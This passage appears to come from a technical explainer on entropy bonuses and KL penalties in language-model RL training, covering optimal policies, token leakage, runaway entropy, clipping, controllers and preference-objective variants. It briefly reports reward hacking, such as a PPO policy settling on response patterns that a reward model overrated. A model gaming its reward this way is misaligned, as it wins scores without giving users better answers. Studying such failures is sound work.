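The entropy term keeps several answers in use. Without it, even a policy rewarded for familiar text collapses onto the answer with the highest total, which is the stock reply at a weight of 1 and the best answer at 0.1.

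The familiarity term guards against reward model errors on text that the reference model would rarely write. For example, a fourth answer could be a meaningless string of rare tokens that the reward model wrongly scores at 1.0 and the reference model would write one time in a million. With only an entropy bonus at τ = 1, the optimal policy writes this string 31% of the time, as often as the best answer. With a KL penalty at β = 1, it writes the string about twice in a million responses. The protection is weaker when the score is higher and β is smaller. With a score of 2.0 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would write the string nearly 10% of the time.

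In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described two roles for the KL term in training models to summarise Reddit posts. It "acts as an entropy bonus", which encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode. It also keeps the policy's outputs from differing too much from those the reward model saw in training. They were concerned with variety during training; for the final human evaluations, they had every model pick its most likely token at each step, so the raters saw one summary per post from each model.

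The remark is correct, but β sets the strength of the hidden bonus. According to *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, developers now tend to use a small fixed β, and many recipes for verifiable rewards omit the KL term. Omitting that term also removes the hidden bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that when β is small, the optimum can itself be narrow.

A developer can also use a KL penalty and a separate entropy bonus together. The optimum is then proportional to

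q^(β/(β+τ)) × e^(r/(β+τ))

If τ equals β, this takes the square root of the reference model's probabilities. Suppose two correct answers have equal rewards, but one is 15 times rarer under the reference model. With the bonus, it is only 3.9 times rarer, whereas a KL penalty alone would preserve the factor of 15. But the square root also turns a probability of one in a million into one in a thousand, so the bonus weakens the protection against nonsense as it restores the rarer answer.

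Schulman and colleagues observe that an entropy bonus without any KL penalty is equivalent, apart from a constant, to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. For a language model, that reference policy picks tokens uniformly at random. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior belief about good text, which the reward then updates. On that view, using only an entropy bonus amounts to a prior under which every string of tokens is equally plausible.

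The size of the vocabulary therefore matters. Suppose one next token is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, with τ = 0.1. With 18 options, the most that an Atari game offers, the optimal policy picks the correct one 99.9% of the time. With 50,000, a realistic vocabulary size for a language model, it picks the correct one only 31% of the time, because the small probabilities of the 49,999 wrong tokens add up. A fine-tuned model starts with nearly all of those tokens close to zero probability, where the bonus pushes only weakly, so a short run may never get near this optimum. The calculation is still a reason to use a much smaller τ for language models than the three-answer example would suggest.

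### Origins in reinforcement learning

The entropy bonus is much older than RLHF and was originally meant to help an algorithm find a good solution. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used small neural networks to search for the highest points of mathematical functions. One of their algorithms also maximised entropy, and it did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure.

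*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning with A3C, which learned Atari games and simulated motor control by running many copies of an agent in parallel. The paper credited Williams and Peng, and found that adding entropy improved exploration by making the policy less likely to settle too early on always repeating a poor choice.

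Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) made entropy part of the goal in *Soft Actor-Critic*, whereas A3C used it as an aid to learning. Their algorithm, tested on simulated robots, trains a policy to succeed at a task while acting as randomly as possible. Its estimate of how good a situation is includes the entropy of future actions, and as the weight on entropy goes to zero, the method becomes ordinary reward maximisation. Haarnoja and colleagues argued that such a policy explores more widely but still avoids clearly unpromising options, much as the policy with τ = 0.1 avoided the worthless answer.

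The usual explanation for these benefits was that a more random agent explores more and so finds more rewards. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested this by calculating each update exactly instead of estimating it from sampled moves, so that finding rewards did not depend on luck. Their agent moved around a grid of 25 squares with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. Without an entropy bonus, about 25% of random starting points led to the lesser reward, but none did when they used a bonus and gradually reduced it during training.

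Ahmed and colleagues explain this by picturing the objective as a landscape whose height is the expected reward. Policies that always head for one particular corner sit on flat ground, and a deep valley of poor policies separates those that head for different corners. An update that only increases the expected reward cannot cross the valley. Adding entropy tilts the flat ground and can open a rising path from the worse policy to the better one.

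They found similar smoothing in two of three simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Walker, where they set the randomness of the actions directly instead of using a bonus. More random policies could be trained with larger learning rates and ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times as high as those of the least random policy tested. In the third task, HalfCheetah, final rewards were about the same at every level of randomness. The policies had only hundreds of parameters and started from random values, so these results are weak evidence about a language model with billions of parameters that already writes well.

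Ahmed and colleagues also treated randomness as temporary. They reduced the bonus over time in the grid, and in the walking tasks they evaluated each policy with its randomness switched off. That makes sense for a robot that needs one good way to walk, but a developer who wants a model to offer ten different poems needs the variety to remain after training. Once the bonus fades to zero, the objective is again average reward alone, which has a narrow optimum.

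### A bonus in the loss or in the reward

The formula "average reward + τ × H" does not specify where the training program adds the entropy. A3C includes it in the loss, the quantity minimised at each update. For a language model, this means calculating the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position and raising each one separately. Soft actor-critic includes entropy in the return, the total reward from a point onwards, so an early choice also gets credit for the variety it makes possible later.

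In a simple example, a model's first token is either A or B. There are four possible continuations after A and only one after B, and all five complete responses earn the same reward. A bonus in the loss makes each token choice as even as possible, so the model picks A half the time. Each response beginning with A then has a probability of 12.5%, and the one beginning with B has 50%. A bonus in the reward favours A because it leads to more options, so the model picks A 80% of the time and each of the five responses has a probability of 20%. Total entropy is 1.39 nats per response with the bonus in the loss and 1.61 with the bonus in the reward, which is the maximum for five responses.

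The optimum derived earlier is therefore the optimum for a bonus in the reward. Schulman and colleagues call this version "proper" and the version in the loss "naive", because a bonus in the loss ignores how an action affects later entropy. They compared the two on Atari games with τ = 0.01, and the proper version did as well or possibly better. They had tuned the other settings for the naive version, which put the proper one at a slight disadvantage, and they ran each version only three times per game. Any gap could be larger for language models, because the first few words of a response often determine what can follow.

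Researchers have added entropy bonuses to both the loss and the reward. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model, describes adding one to the loss as a common strategy, but its effect varied widely with the dataset in the paper's runs, which used verifiable rewards. Stiennon and colleagues put the KL penalty, which implicitly includes an entropy bonus, in the reward. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, put a plain entropy bonus in the reward, but it did not prevent over-optimisation in their experiments.

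Putting the entropy bonus in the reward makes the reward depend on the policy being trained, which adds an extra term to each update. That term averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one, as *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) shows for the KL penalty. Developers can therefore treat the adjusted score as an ordinary reward and use any policy-gradient algorithm.

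A bonus in the reward also favours longer responses, because they usually have more total entropy. Suppose a model averages 0.17 nats per token and τ = 0.05. A 100-token response gets an average bonus of 0.85 and a 200-token response gets 1.7, which may be enough to outweigh a difference in quality. Schulman and colleagues saw a related effect in Atari games with a different algorithm, soft Q-learning. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty against a uniform policy changed each step's reward only by a constant, but it made a big difference to the results, because a positive constant encourages longer games.

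Çağatan and Akgün avoid this by averaging the bonus over the tokens in the response. As a side effect, the weight on a response's log-probability becomes τ divided by the response's length, so each nat counts for less in a long response than in a short one. A bonus in the loss does not create the same incentive, because it gives no credit to the choice to continue writing.

### Entropy per token and entropy per response

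Entropy per token is a property of the whole next-token distribution, as *ARES* (2025) notes, so the same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and at a low-entropy position in another.

On average, the token entropies along a response add up exactly to the entropy of the policy's distribution over whole responses, because the policy's choice of tokens is the only source of randomness. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation this way, as a decision process in which each token is an action and the next state is the text with that token added.

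Since entropy counts new wordings as well as new ideas, the entropy per response splits into two parts, provided that each response has one meaning:

entropy per response = entropy of the meaning + average entropy of the wording, given the meaning

Suppose a model always gives the same advice in 100 tokens but chooses evenly between two synonyms at each of 20 places. It can write about a million different responses, with an entropy of 13.9 nats per response, or 0.14 per token, but the entropy of its meaning is zero. A second model chooses evenly among eight different pieces of advice, each with a fixed wording of 100 tokens. Its entropy is only 2.08 nats per response, or 0.02 per token, but all of it is entropy of meaning.

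An entropy bonus is the same for variety in wording as for variety in ideas. Swapping synonyms rarely lowers the reward, while a different idea may well score lower, so the easiest way for the policy to increase its entropy is to vary its wording. Training to the exact optimum would not solve this. If two ideas earn equal rewards but one has 1,000 possible wordings and the other has 10, the optimal policy spreads its probability evenly over the 1,010 responses, and the first idea gets 99% of it.

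The location of a model's entropy therefore matters as much as the amount. *HTPO* (2026) examined more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote in answer to 500 mathematics questions. The tokens with the lowest average entropy mostly completed a word or a sentence, while high-entropy tokens tended to influence the direction of the reasoning. In mathematics, at least, much of the entropy seems to occur where choosing a different token could change the course of the reasoning.

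High entropy does not guarantee this, however. In a study of training with verifiable rewards, *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that entropy was high near both the beginning and the end of responses. Intervening on high-entropy tokens near the beginning affected whether the final answer was right, but intervening on those near the end made very little difference. A bonus that treats every position alike would act partly on these late choices. The same should apply to learned preferences, although late choices may affect the score from a reward model that scores style, even when they don't affect whether the answer is correct.

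*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), which compared a base model with its aligned version, correctly argues that variation at the token level is necessary for variety in meaning but does not guarantee it. The paper goes too far in concluding that the aligned model's low token entropy makes it incapable of semantically diverse outputs. The model with eight pieces of advice has almost no entropy at most positions, because a single choice near the start determines everything that follows. Low average entropy per token rules out variety in meaning only if the total entropy over the response is also close to zero.

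Measuring semantic entropy (the entropy over meanings) directly requires sampling several responses and grouping them by meaning, which takes more computation than reading token probabilities the model has already produced. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses semantic and token entropy for different purposes in training with verifiable rewards. It uses semantic entropy to order the training questions from easier to harder, and it tries to prevent collapse by applying stronger KL penalties to the low-entropy tokens most at risk.

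## Does the bonus work in language models, and what are its side effects?

A fixed-weight entropy bonus has usually made little difference to a language model's performance. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on a related training method, describes the benefits in recent studies as minimal or ambiguous. Too large a weight can ruin a training run, though, and a weight that is safe with one dataset may be far too large with another. Most trials used verifiable rewards, so there is less evidence on learned preferences.

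### Trials with learned preferences

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested the bonus as one of several ways to make PPO more stable. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. With plain PPO, the policy settled into a few response patterns that earned unusually high scores. Its answers became longer and more predictable, and neither human judges nor GPT-4 rated the higher-scoring answers as better.

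The researchers tried several restraints on the policy, but only the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, and the entropy bonus kept training stable over a long run. The bonus was extremely sensitive to its settings and to details of the code, and some configurations failed. Even a good configuration had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty, so they recommended the penalty.

Their finding is unsurprising, since the KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. The experiment is old and concerns stability more than variety, but it compares the two restraints in the same preference-based setup.

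Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, more recently tested the entropy bonus on two sizes of Qwen2.5. For each size, they trained a separate reward model on a public preference dataset, then trained the policy against it with PPO and no KL penalty. Adding a bonus with a weight of 0.001 lowered the average reward from 3.24 to 3.19 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 2.88 to 2.87 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each drop was about 1.5% of the reward gained over the starting model, small enough that a repeat run could easily reverse it.

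It is also unclear whether a lower reward was a bad result. Huang and colleagues evaluated each policy with the reward model they had trained it on, treated its scores as correct and did not study reward hacking. A slightly lower score could therefore mean worse answers or less reward hacking. Çağatan and Akgün's experiments provide more direct evidence on this question, and in them a bonus did not prevent over-optimisation. Average reward also does not measure whether the bonus preserved variety.

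One measurement from this study suggests that the problem the bonus addresses was milder here than in mathematics. Without a bonus, the average probability of the policy's most likely next token rose to about 0.99 in the runs with verifiable rewards, but only to about 0.88 in the preference run. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards, arguing that a right-or-wrong reward encourages the policy to settle on a single valid path. The tasks may also explain some of it, since an open-ended request usually allows more choices of wording than a calculation.

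### Trials with verifiable rewards

In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) compared GRPO training with and without a bonus on MATH, a set of competition problems, and evaluated the trained models on six mathematics tests. Huang and colleagues used PPO to train on the same problems and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

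| Model | Test | Weight of the bonus | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average of six mathematics tests | 0.002 | 44.95% | 45.22% | Shen |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 0.001 | 57.04% | 56.64% | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 0.001 | 64.12% | 63.20% | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 0.001 | 73.52% | 73.66% | Huang and colleagues |
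| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 0.001 | 72.38% | 72.60% | Huang and colleagues |

Every change in the table is smaller than one percentage point. Scores on some of the individual tests behind Shen's average changed more, but in both directions. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 54.6% on the hardest MATH problems and fell from 19.2% to 16.7% on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems. The model attempted each AIME problem four times, so the fall amounts to three fewer correct answers out of 120. On a second model, which had already learned to reason from examples, the six-test average rose from 61.6% to 62.5%. Shen also cites an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which changing the weight of the bonus left accuracy unchanged.

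The entropy curves are more informative than the scores. In Shen's run without a bonus, entropy had largely disappeared after about 175 steps. With the bonus, entropy persisted but began to swing sharply from about the same point. Accuracy levelled off at around that step in both runs, so keeping entropy above zero was not enough to keep the model improving. The policy may have been random where randomness did not lead to better solutions.

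### How probability leaks to bad tokens

Shen attributes the problem to the size of the vocabulary, as do Huang and colleagues. A language model may choose among 100,000 or more tokens, and at most points in a sentence nearly all of them would be wrong. An entropy bonus raises the probability of all the unlikely tokens, whether or not they make sense.

Suppose that one good token has a reward r of 5 and each of 100,000 bad tokens has a reward of 0. The optimal policy gives each token a probability proportional to e^(r/τ). At τ = 0.5, the good token has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000, and each bad token has a weight of 1, so the bad tokens together hold 100,000 / 122,000 of the probability, or 82%. Halving τ to 0.25 raises the good token's weight to e^20, or about 485 million, and reduces the bad tokens' share to 0.02%.

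A share of 0.02% sounds negligible, but a response contains many tokens. If each one has a probability ε of being bad, the chance that a response of T tokens contains no bad token is

(1 − ε)^T

At τ = 0.25 that chance is 81% for 1,000 tokens, so about 19% of such responses contain at least one bad token. The table extends the example to other weights and lengths:

| τ | Probability held by bad tokens | 100-token responses with a bad token | 1,000-token responses with a bad token | 10,000-token responses with a bad token |
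|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.57% | 44% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

A developer who is content with short responses could use τ = 0.25, but that weight would spoil most 10,000-token responses. A very small τ avoids the leak, but the policy then rarely uses good tokens other than the best one, which the bonus is meant to encourage. For example, the developer might want the policy to sometimes use a second good token worth 4.5. In a choice between that token and the best one, the policy picks it 7.6% of the time at τ = 0.2, 0.7% at τ = 0.1, and about once in 22,000 times at τ = 0.05. For 1,000-token responses, the useful weights in this example therefore lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.25.

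Real experiments use much smaller weights, typically between 0.0001 and 0.01, but the differences in value between tokens are also much smaller, because a model can often recover from one poor word. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a bad token lowers the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, the good token's value is only 0.05 higher. The bad tokens then hold 82% of the probability at τ = 0.005 and 0.02% at τ = 0.0025. Both weights are well within the range that researchers use. These figures describe the optimum, which a short training run may never approach.

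Shen's theoretical analysis reaches a similar conclusion about length and vocabulary. It gives an upper limit on how far a policy trained with a bonus can fall short of the best possible reward. One part of that limit shrinks as training converges, but the other part remains:

τ × (T ln V − ln N)

T is the maximum length, V the vocabulary size and N the number of optimal responses. With τ = 0.002, 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and one optimal response, the limit is 23, which guarantees nothing if a response can earn at most 1. The formula covers the worst case, so it does not predict that a bonus will do that much damage. It does show why guarantees that are useful in small games don't help here.

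The ln N term suggests that a bonus should do better when there are many good options. Shen tested this in an artificial task with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. This is mildly encouraging for learned preferences, because a request for a story has more acceptable continuations than an equation does. But the acceptable tokens are still a tiny fraction of the vocabulary.

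### Testing the effect of length

Huang and colleagues tested the leak explanation by varying the maximum response length. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model using verifiable rewards and bonus weights of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. When they limited responses to 512 tokens on MATH or 32 on Countdown, the two smaller weights improved accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more on MATH, all three weights reduced accuracy. With a limit of 512 tokens on Countdown, even the smallest weight no longer helped.

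The largest bonus weight reduced accuracy on Countdown by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it reduced accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero.

These results match the prediction that longer responses tolerate less randomness. But the survival formula alone is too simple because it assumes that one bad token ruins everything after it, whereas a model can sometimes correct a mistake. The researchers also evaluated their policies with top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. This would remove a leak of 0.02%, so the losses on the test must have come through training, where the researchers sampled from the full distribution. Bad tokens could have spoiled many of the training responses, or the bonus could also have distorted the relative probabilities of the most likely tokens.

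The same study has better evidence for the leak than the length test. When Huang and colleagues applied a bonus only to tokens that were already plausible under the model, accuracy improved at both model sizes. Widening this set from tokens covering 99% of the probability to those covering 99.9% lowered the smaller model's Countdown accuracy from 66.96% to 65.7%. This suggests that the harm comes at least partly from the least likely tokens rather than from randomness in general.

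Sampling settings could hide this side effect from developers who use learned preferences. A chatbot that samples only from its most likely tokens may give responses that seem fine even when its full distribution contains far more nonsense than before. The nonsense would show up if someone raised the sampling temperature or removed that restriction to get more varied responses.

### Runaway entropy

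In some runs the bonus outweighs the reward, and entropy keeps rising until the text becomes incoherent. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes this happening to a search agent built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The agent answered questions by looking up documents and was trained with verifiable rewards. Without entropy control, its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats per token over 250 steps. Verma then added a bonus to stop the decline, and entropy rose uncontrollably until the agent wrote incoherent text.

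The bonus caused the explosion. Once its weight was large enough to outweigh the reward, the policy could gain more by being uncertain than by answering questions. Verma then tried a smaller weight, which did not solve the problem, but gives two accounts of what happened. According to the main chapter, the original collapse returned, while a table in the appendix lists a slower explosion and a temporary peak in accuracy.

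A fixed bonus has a stable optimum in theory, and Huang and colleagues completed runs at a weight of 0.001 with almost no loss of accuracy. Verma concludes that no fixed weight can be stable, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training and the weight does not, but tests of two weights on one agent are too little evidence for that. A weight that works early in a run may still be wrong later, which matches the sudden swings that Shen saw after a calm start.

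The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests how runaway entropy could begin. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on the update. The entropy bonus still pushes the policy towards randomness on that prompt, with nothing to oppose it. As the text becomes more random, all the responses fail on more prompts, and the reward loses its effect on those prompts too.

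*Magistral* shows that the bonus's effect depends on the dataset. Its developers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and verifiable rewards on two datasets, using the same bonus weight for both. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the dataset contained only mathematics, but exploded when it mixed mathematics and programming. Tuning the weight on the first dataset would not have revealed the problem on the second. The team listed the bonus among its unsuccessful approaches and instead controlled entropy by adjusting a limit on PPO-style updates.

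A learned reward model gives slightly different scores to almost any two responses, so the reward would rarely stop affecting the update entirely. A KL penalty would also pull the policy back towards ordinary text. Both should make an explosion less likely in preference training, but the failed configurations in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* are a reason not to rely on them. The reward model may also score incoherent text very inaccurately.

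### Longer and more repetitive answers

A bonus can change the length of responses even when it is part of the loss and so gives no direct credit for writing more. Shen found that answers became slightly longer in the middle and later stages of training, and suggested that a less certain model tends to keep writing. A model ends its response by choosing a stop token. If it would choose that token with a probability of 99% at the end of its answer and the bonus reduces this to 90%, it continues ten times as often. In the middle of an answer, where stopping is unlikely, the bonus makes the model more likely to stop too early, so the overall effect on length could go either way.

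*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* reports that adding an entropy bonus lengthened one model's answers and slightly shortened another's, with both models trained on verifiable rewards. Answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 2,530 tokens after plain GRPO and 3,109 after GRPO with the bonus, an increase of 23%. Answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 980 tokens without the bonus and 946 with it.

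Shen also tried a bonus restricted to the likelier tokens but kept its weight fixed. Partway through training, entropy rose sharply and the answers grew longer, repeating patterns of reasoning without improving the score. Restricting the bonus to sensible tokens can therefore prevent nonsense but still leave answers needlessly long. This problem could be harder to notice when the reward is learned from preferences, because a reward model biased towards long answers would give them higher scores.

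The bonus also increased GPU time per update by about 8% and 4% over plain GRPO in Shen's two setups.

### Where a bonus has helped

Yang and colleagues observe in their survey that researchers have obtained strong results both with and without an explicit entropy bonus, and conclude that its importance depends heavily on context. The cases where it helped have little in common, although two of them suggest what it may be good for.

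One side effect of the bonus is faster learning. Shen's first model matched plain GRPO's best score after 49 GPU-hours with the bonus and 57 without it. The second model took 215 GPU-hours with the bonus and 237 without it. These savings of 14% and 9% already account for the slower updates with the bonus. They are larger than the gains in final accuracy, so a developer with a limited budget might benefit from a bonus even if it barely changes the final result.

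*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* reports the largest improvement in accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 34.9% over six mathematics tests after plain GRPO and 40.8% when an entropy bonus was added. Accuracy improved even though entropy exploded and the researchers judged the training unstable, so rising entropy does not always mean that a run has already failed.

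Much of that gain comes from comparing the bonus run with a weak baseline. The model scored 37.8% before this training, so plain GRPO had made it worse, and the bonus run improved on the starting score by only three percentage points. Differences in answer length probably contributed as well. On one set of olympiad problems, answers averaged 1,007 tokens after plain GRPO and 2,944 with the bonus, and the shorter answers may have left out reasoning that the model needed.

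Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a fairer test, because its answers were about the same length with and without the bonus. Average accuracy rose from 38.7% to 39.6% with the bonus. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 60.7% to 62.8%, as one would expect if the bonus had preserved some alternative approaches. With the smaller model, however, average accuracy rose more than this share did.

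## What can replace a fixed entropy bonus?

A fixed bonus keeps the same weight while the pressure towards collapse changes, and it pushes probability towards every token in the vocabulary, including useless ones. Researchers have therefore tried adjusting the weight during training, changing the updates that lower entropy, and limiting the bonus to sensible tokens. Almost all of that work uses verifiable rewards. A smaller group of papers changes the preference objective so that developers can set the entropy weight separately from the pull towards the reference model.

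### Adjusting the weight during training

Skywork-OR1, a reasoning model from 2025, used a rule that requires a target entropy instead of a fixed weight. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes the rule and tests it. At each training step:

- If entropy is below the target, the bonus has weight c, and c then rises by a small fixed amount.
- If entropy is at or above the target, the bonus is off, and c falls by the same amount.

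With an increment of 0.0001, for example, fifty steps below the target raise c by 0.005. The bonus switches off as soon as entropy recovers, but c falls slowly, so the bonus is nearly as strong the next time entropy drops below the target.

The test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO and verifiable rewards, and set the target to the model's entropy before training. Entropy fell sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off. The model became more accurate without a lasting loss of entropy, which counts against reading the fitted law of Cui and colleagues as a trade of entropy for accuracy.

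Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) use a faster controller in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. It doubles the weight whenever entropy is below its starting level and halves it whenever entropy is above. In one of their methods, six doublings are enough to raise the weight from 0.001 to its maximum of 0.05. Unlike in the Skywork rule, the weight can also become negative and push entropy down, which is useful in runs where entropy rises out of control.

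The developer still has to choose a target entropy for the controller. Both of these tests used the entropy at the start of training, but a model that enters preference training has often lost much of its variety during supervised fine-tuning. Holding its entropy at that level would keep its outputs narrow.

### Changing the updates that lower entropy

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of responses. To keep the policy from moving too far on old data, they compute the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. Once that ratio leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, clipping prevents the token from contributing updates that would move the ratio further outside it.

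Clipping changes entropy because its limits affect rare and common tokens differently. If the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, it does not restrict a token at 90%, because the limit would be 108%. A token at 1% stops at about 1.2%, even if it belongs to a correct answer and raising it further would increase entropy. The lower limit has the opposite effect, since it keeps the probability of rare tokens from falling too far when they receive a poor reward.

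*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested five settings with verifiable rewards:

| Limits on the ratio | Range for a token that starts at 1% | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.8% to 1.28% | Rose |
| None | No limit | Fell, but stayed higher than in the runs below |
| 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.88% to 1.2% | Fell less than with the default |
| 0.8 to 1.2 (default) | 0.8% to 1.2% | Collapsed |
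| 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.72% to 1.2% | Collapsed furthest |

The first setting comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 has a compounding effect. After ten rounds at the limit, a good token that started at 1% would have a probability of about 12% instead of 6%. With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under the default range and rose faster under DAPO's.

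Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.28, the entropy at that position can fall by at most 20% and rise by at most 28% in one round. This gives little protection over a whole run, since ten falls of 20% would remove 89% of the entropy. Their method, ADAPO, therefore adjusts the upper limit between 1.2 and 1.32 during training, raising it when entropy is below its starting level and lowering it when above. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) instead makes the limits depend on each token's probability, so that the ratio can vary more for rare tokens than for common ones.

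Rounding errors can undo these adjustments. Common training software stores log-probabilities in bfloat16, a compact number format. Near −4.6, the log-probability of a 1% token, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/32, so rounding can change a ratio by about 3%. On average, rounding makes the ratio slightly too high, and rare tokens reach the upper limit too soon.

Petrenko and colleagues found that this rounding changed the clipping of fewer than one token in a thousand. But when they removed it and trained in a more precise format, entropy rose rapidly in a DAPO run where it had been collapsing. They suspect that some of the entropy collapse in earlier studies came from the number formats used.

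Their other method, REPO, adjusts each token's advantage. Let L be the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position, so that rare tokens have a negative L. One version, REPO-R, replaces the advantage A with

A − ζ × |A| × L

where ζ is the weight that the controller doubles and halves. With ζ = 0.05 and L = −4, a rare token's advantage rises from 1 to 1.2 if it did well, and from −1 to −0.8 if it did badly. When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, A is zero and so is the adjustment, so REPO-R, unlike a fixed bonus, does not push towards randomness on that prompt.

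A second version, REPO-D, is on average identical to an entropy bonus whose weight varies by position. It takes less memory than an exact entropy bonus because it needs only the probability of the token the model generated, rather than the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

Petrenko and colleagues tested these methods with verifiable rewards on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps by writing code. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with REPO-R and ADAPO kept theirs steady and scored higher than models trained with GRPO and DAPO, the methods that REPO-R and ADAPO modify. Models trained on one task with REPO-R also learned the other task better afterwards than models trained with GRPO. This could matter for preference training too, since other training often follows it.

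The best AppWorld scores, however, came from plain RLOO with the more precise number format and no entropy control. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 79% of the standard test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. RLOO made one update per batch in these runs, so it avoided the repeated updates that speed up entropy loss. Training is slower this way because the system has to wait for fresh responses before each update.

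Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov and KL-Cov act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance between probability and advantage, and therefore to the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov blocks updates from some of these tokens, and KL-Cov uses a KL penalty to limit the updates.

### Limiting the bonus to some tokens

A bonus that counts only plausible tokens doesn't push probability onto the rest of the vocabulary. In the earlier example, one token was worth 5, another 4.5 and 100,000 others nothing, and an ordinary bonus at τ = 0.5 gave most of the probability to the worthless tokens. If the bonus counts only the entropy between the two good tokens, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time and the other 27%, and never picks a worthless one.

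Huang and colleagues' bonus for plausible tokens works on this principle, and it improved accuracy with verifiable rewards. Because it selects tokens by the model's own probabilities, it gives no support to a good alternative that has already become very rare. The weight also still has to be set, since entropy rose sharply even with a restricted bonus when Shen used a fixed weight.

Tokens can also be selected by their advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* traces most of the entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages, and controls entropy without a bonus by changing how much those tokens count in the loss. With a learned reward, reducing their weight would also slow learning from the responses that the reward model scores highest, whether or not those scores are accurate.

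### Separate weights in the preference objective

The entropy bonus and the familiarity term inside the KL penalty share the weight β, and DPO inherits this pairing because it comes from the same objective. Adding a separate bonus with weight τ raises the total weight on entropy to β + τ. The ratio

g = (β + τ) / β

describes the balance. At g = 1 the objective is the ordinary one, at g = 2 entropy counts twice as much as familiarity, and below 1 the extra bonus is negative and makes the policy narrower.

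Two teams derived the same modified version of DPO from this objective, for nearly opposite reasons. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, 2025) wanted to preserve variety and called their method Soft Preference Learning (SPL). Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024) mainly wanted a sharper policy and called theirs H-DPO.

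The derivation starts from the optimum already given for a KL penalty with a separate bonus. Written with g, a response's optimal probability P is proportional to

q^(1/g) × e^(r/(gβ))

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r = gβ ln P − β ln q + constant

where q is again the response's probability under the reference model. As in DPO, the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The predicted probability that people prefer A to B is then 1 / (1 + e^−x), where

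x = gβ ln(P(A)/P(B)) − β ln(q(A)/q(B))

The only change from DPO is the factor g in front of the policy's own term.

This factor determines how strongly the policy exaggerates a majority preference. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response, 20% prefer another, and the reference model finds them equally likely. At β = 0.1 the optimum is:

| g | Separate bonus τ | How often the policy gives the majority's choice |
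|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0 | 99.9999% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 97% |
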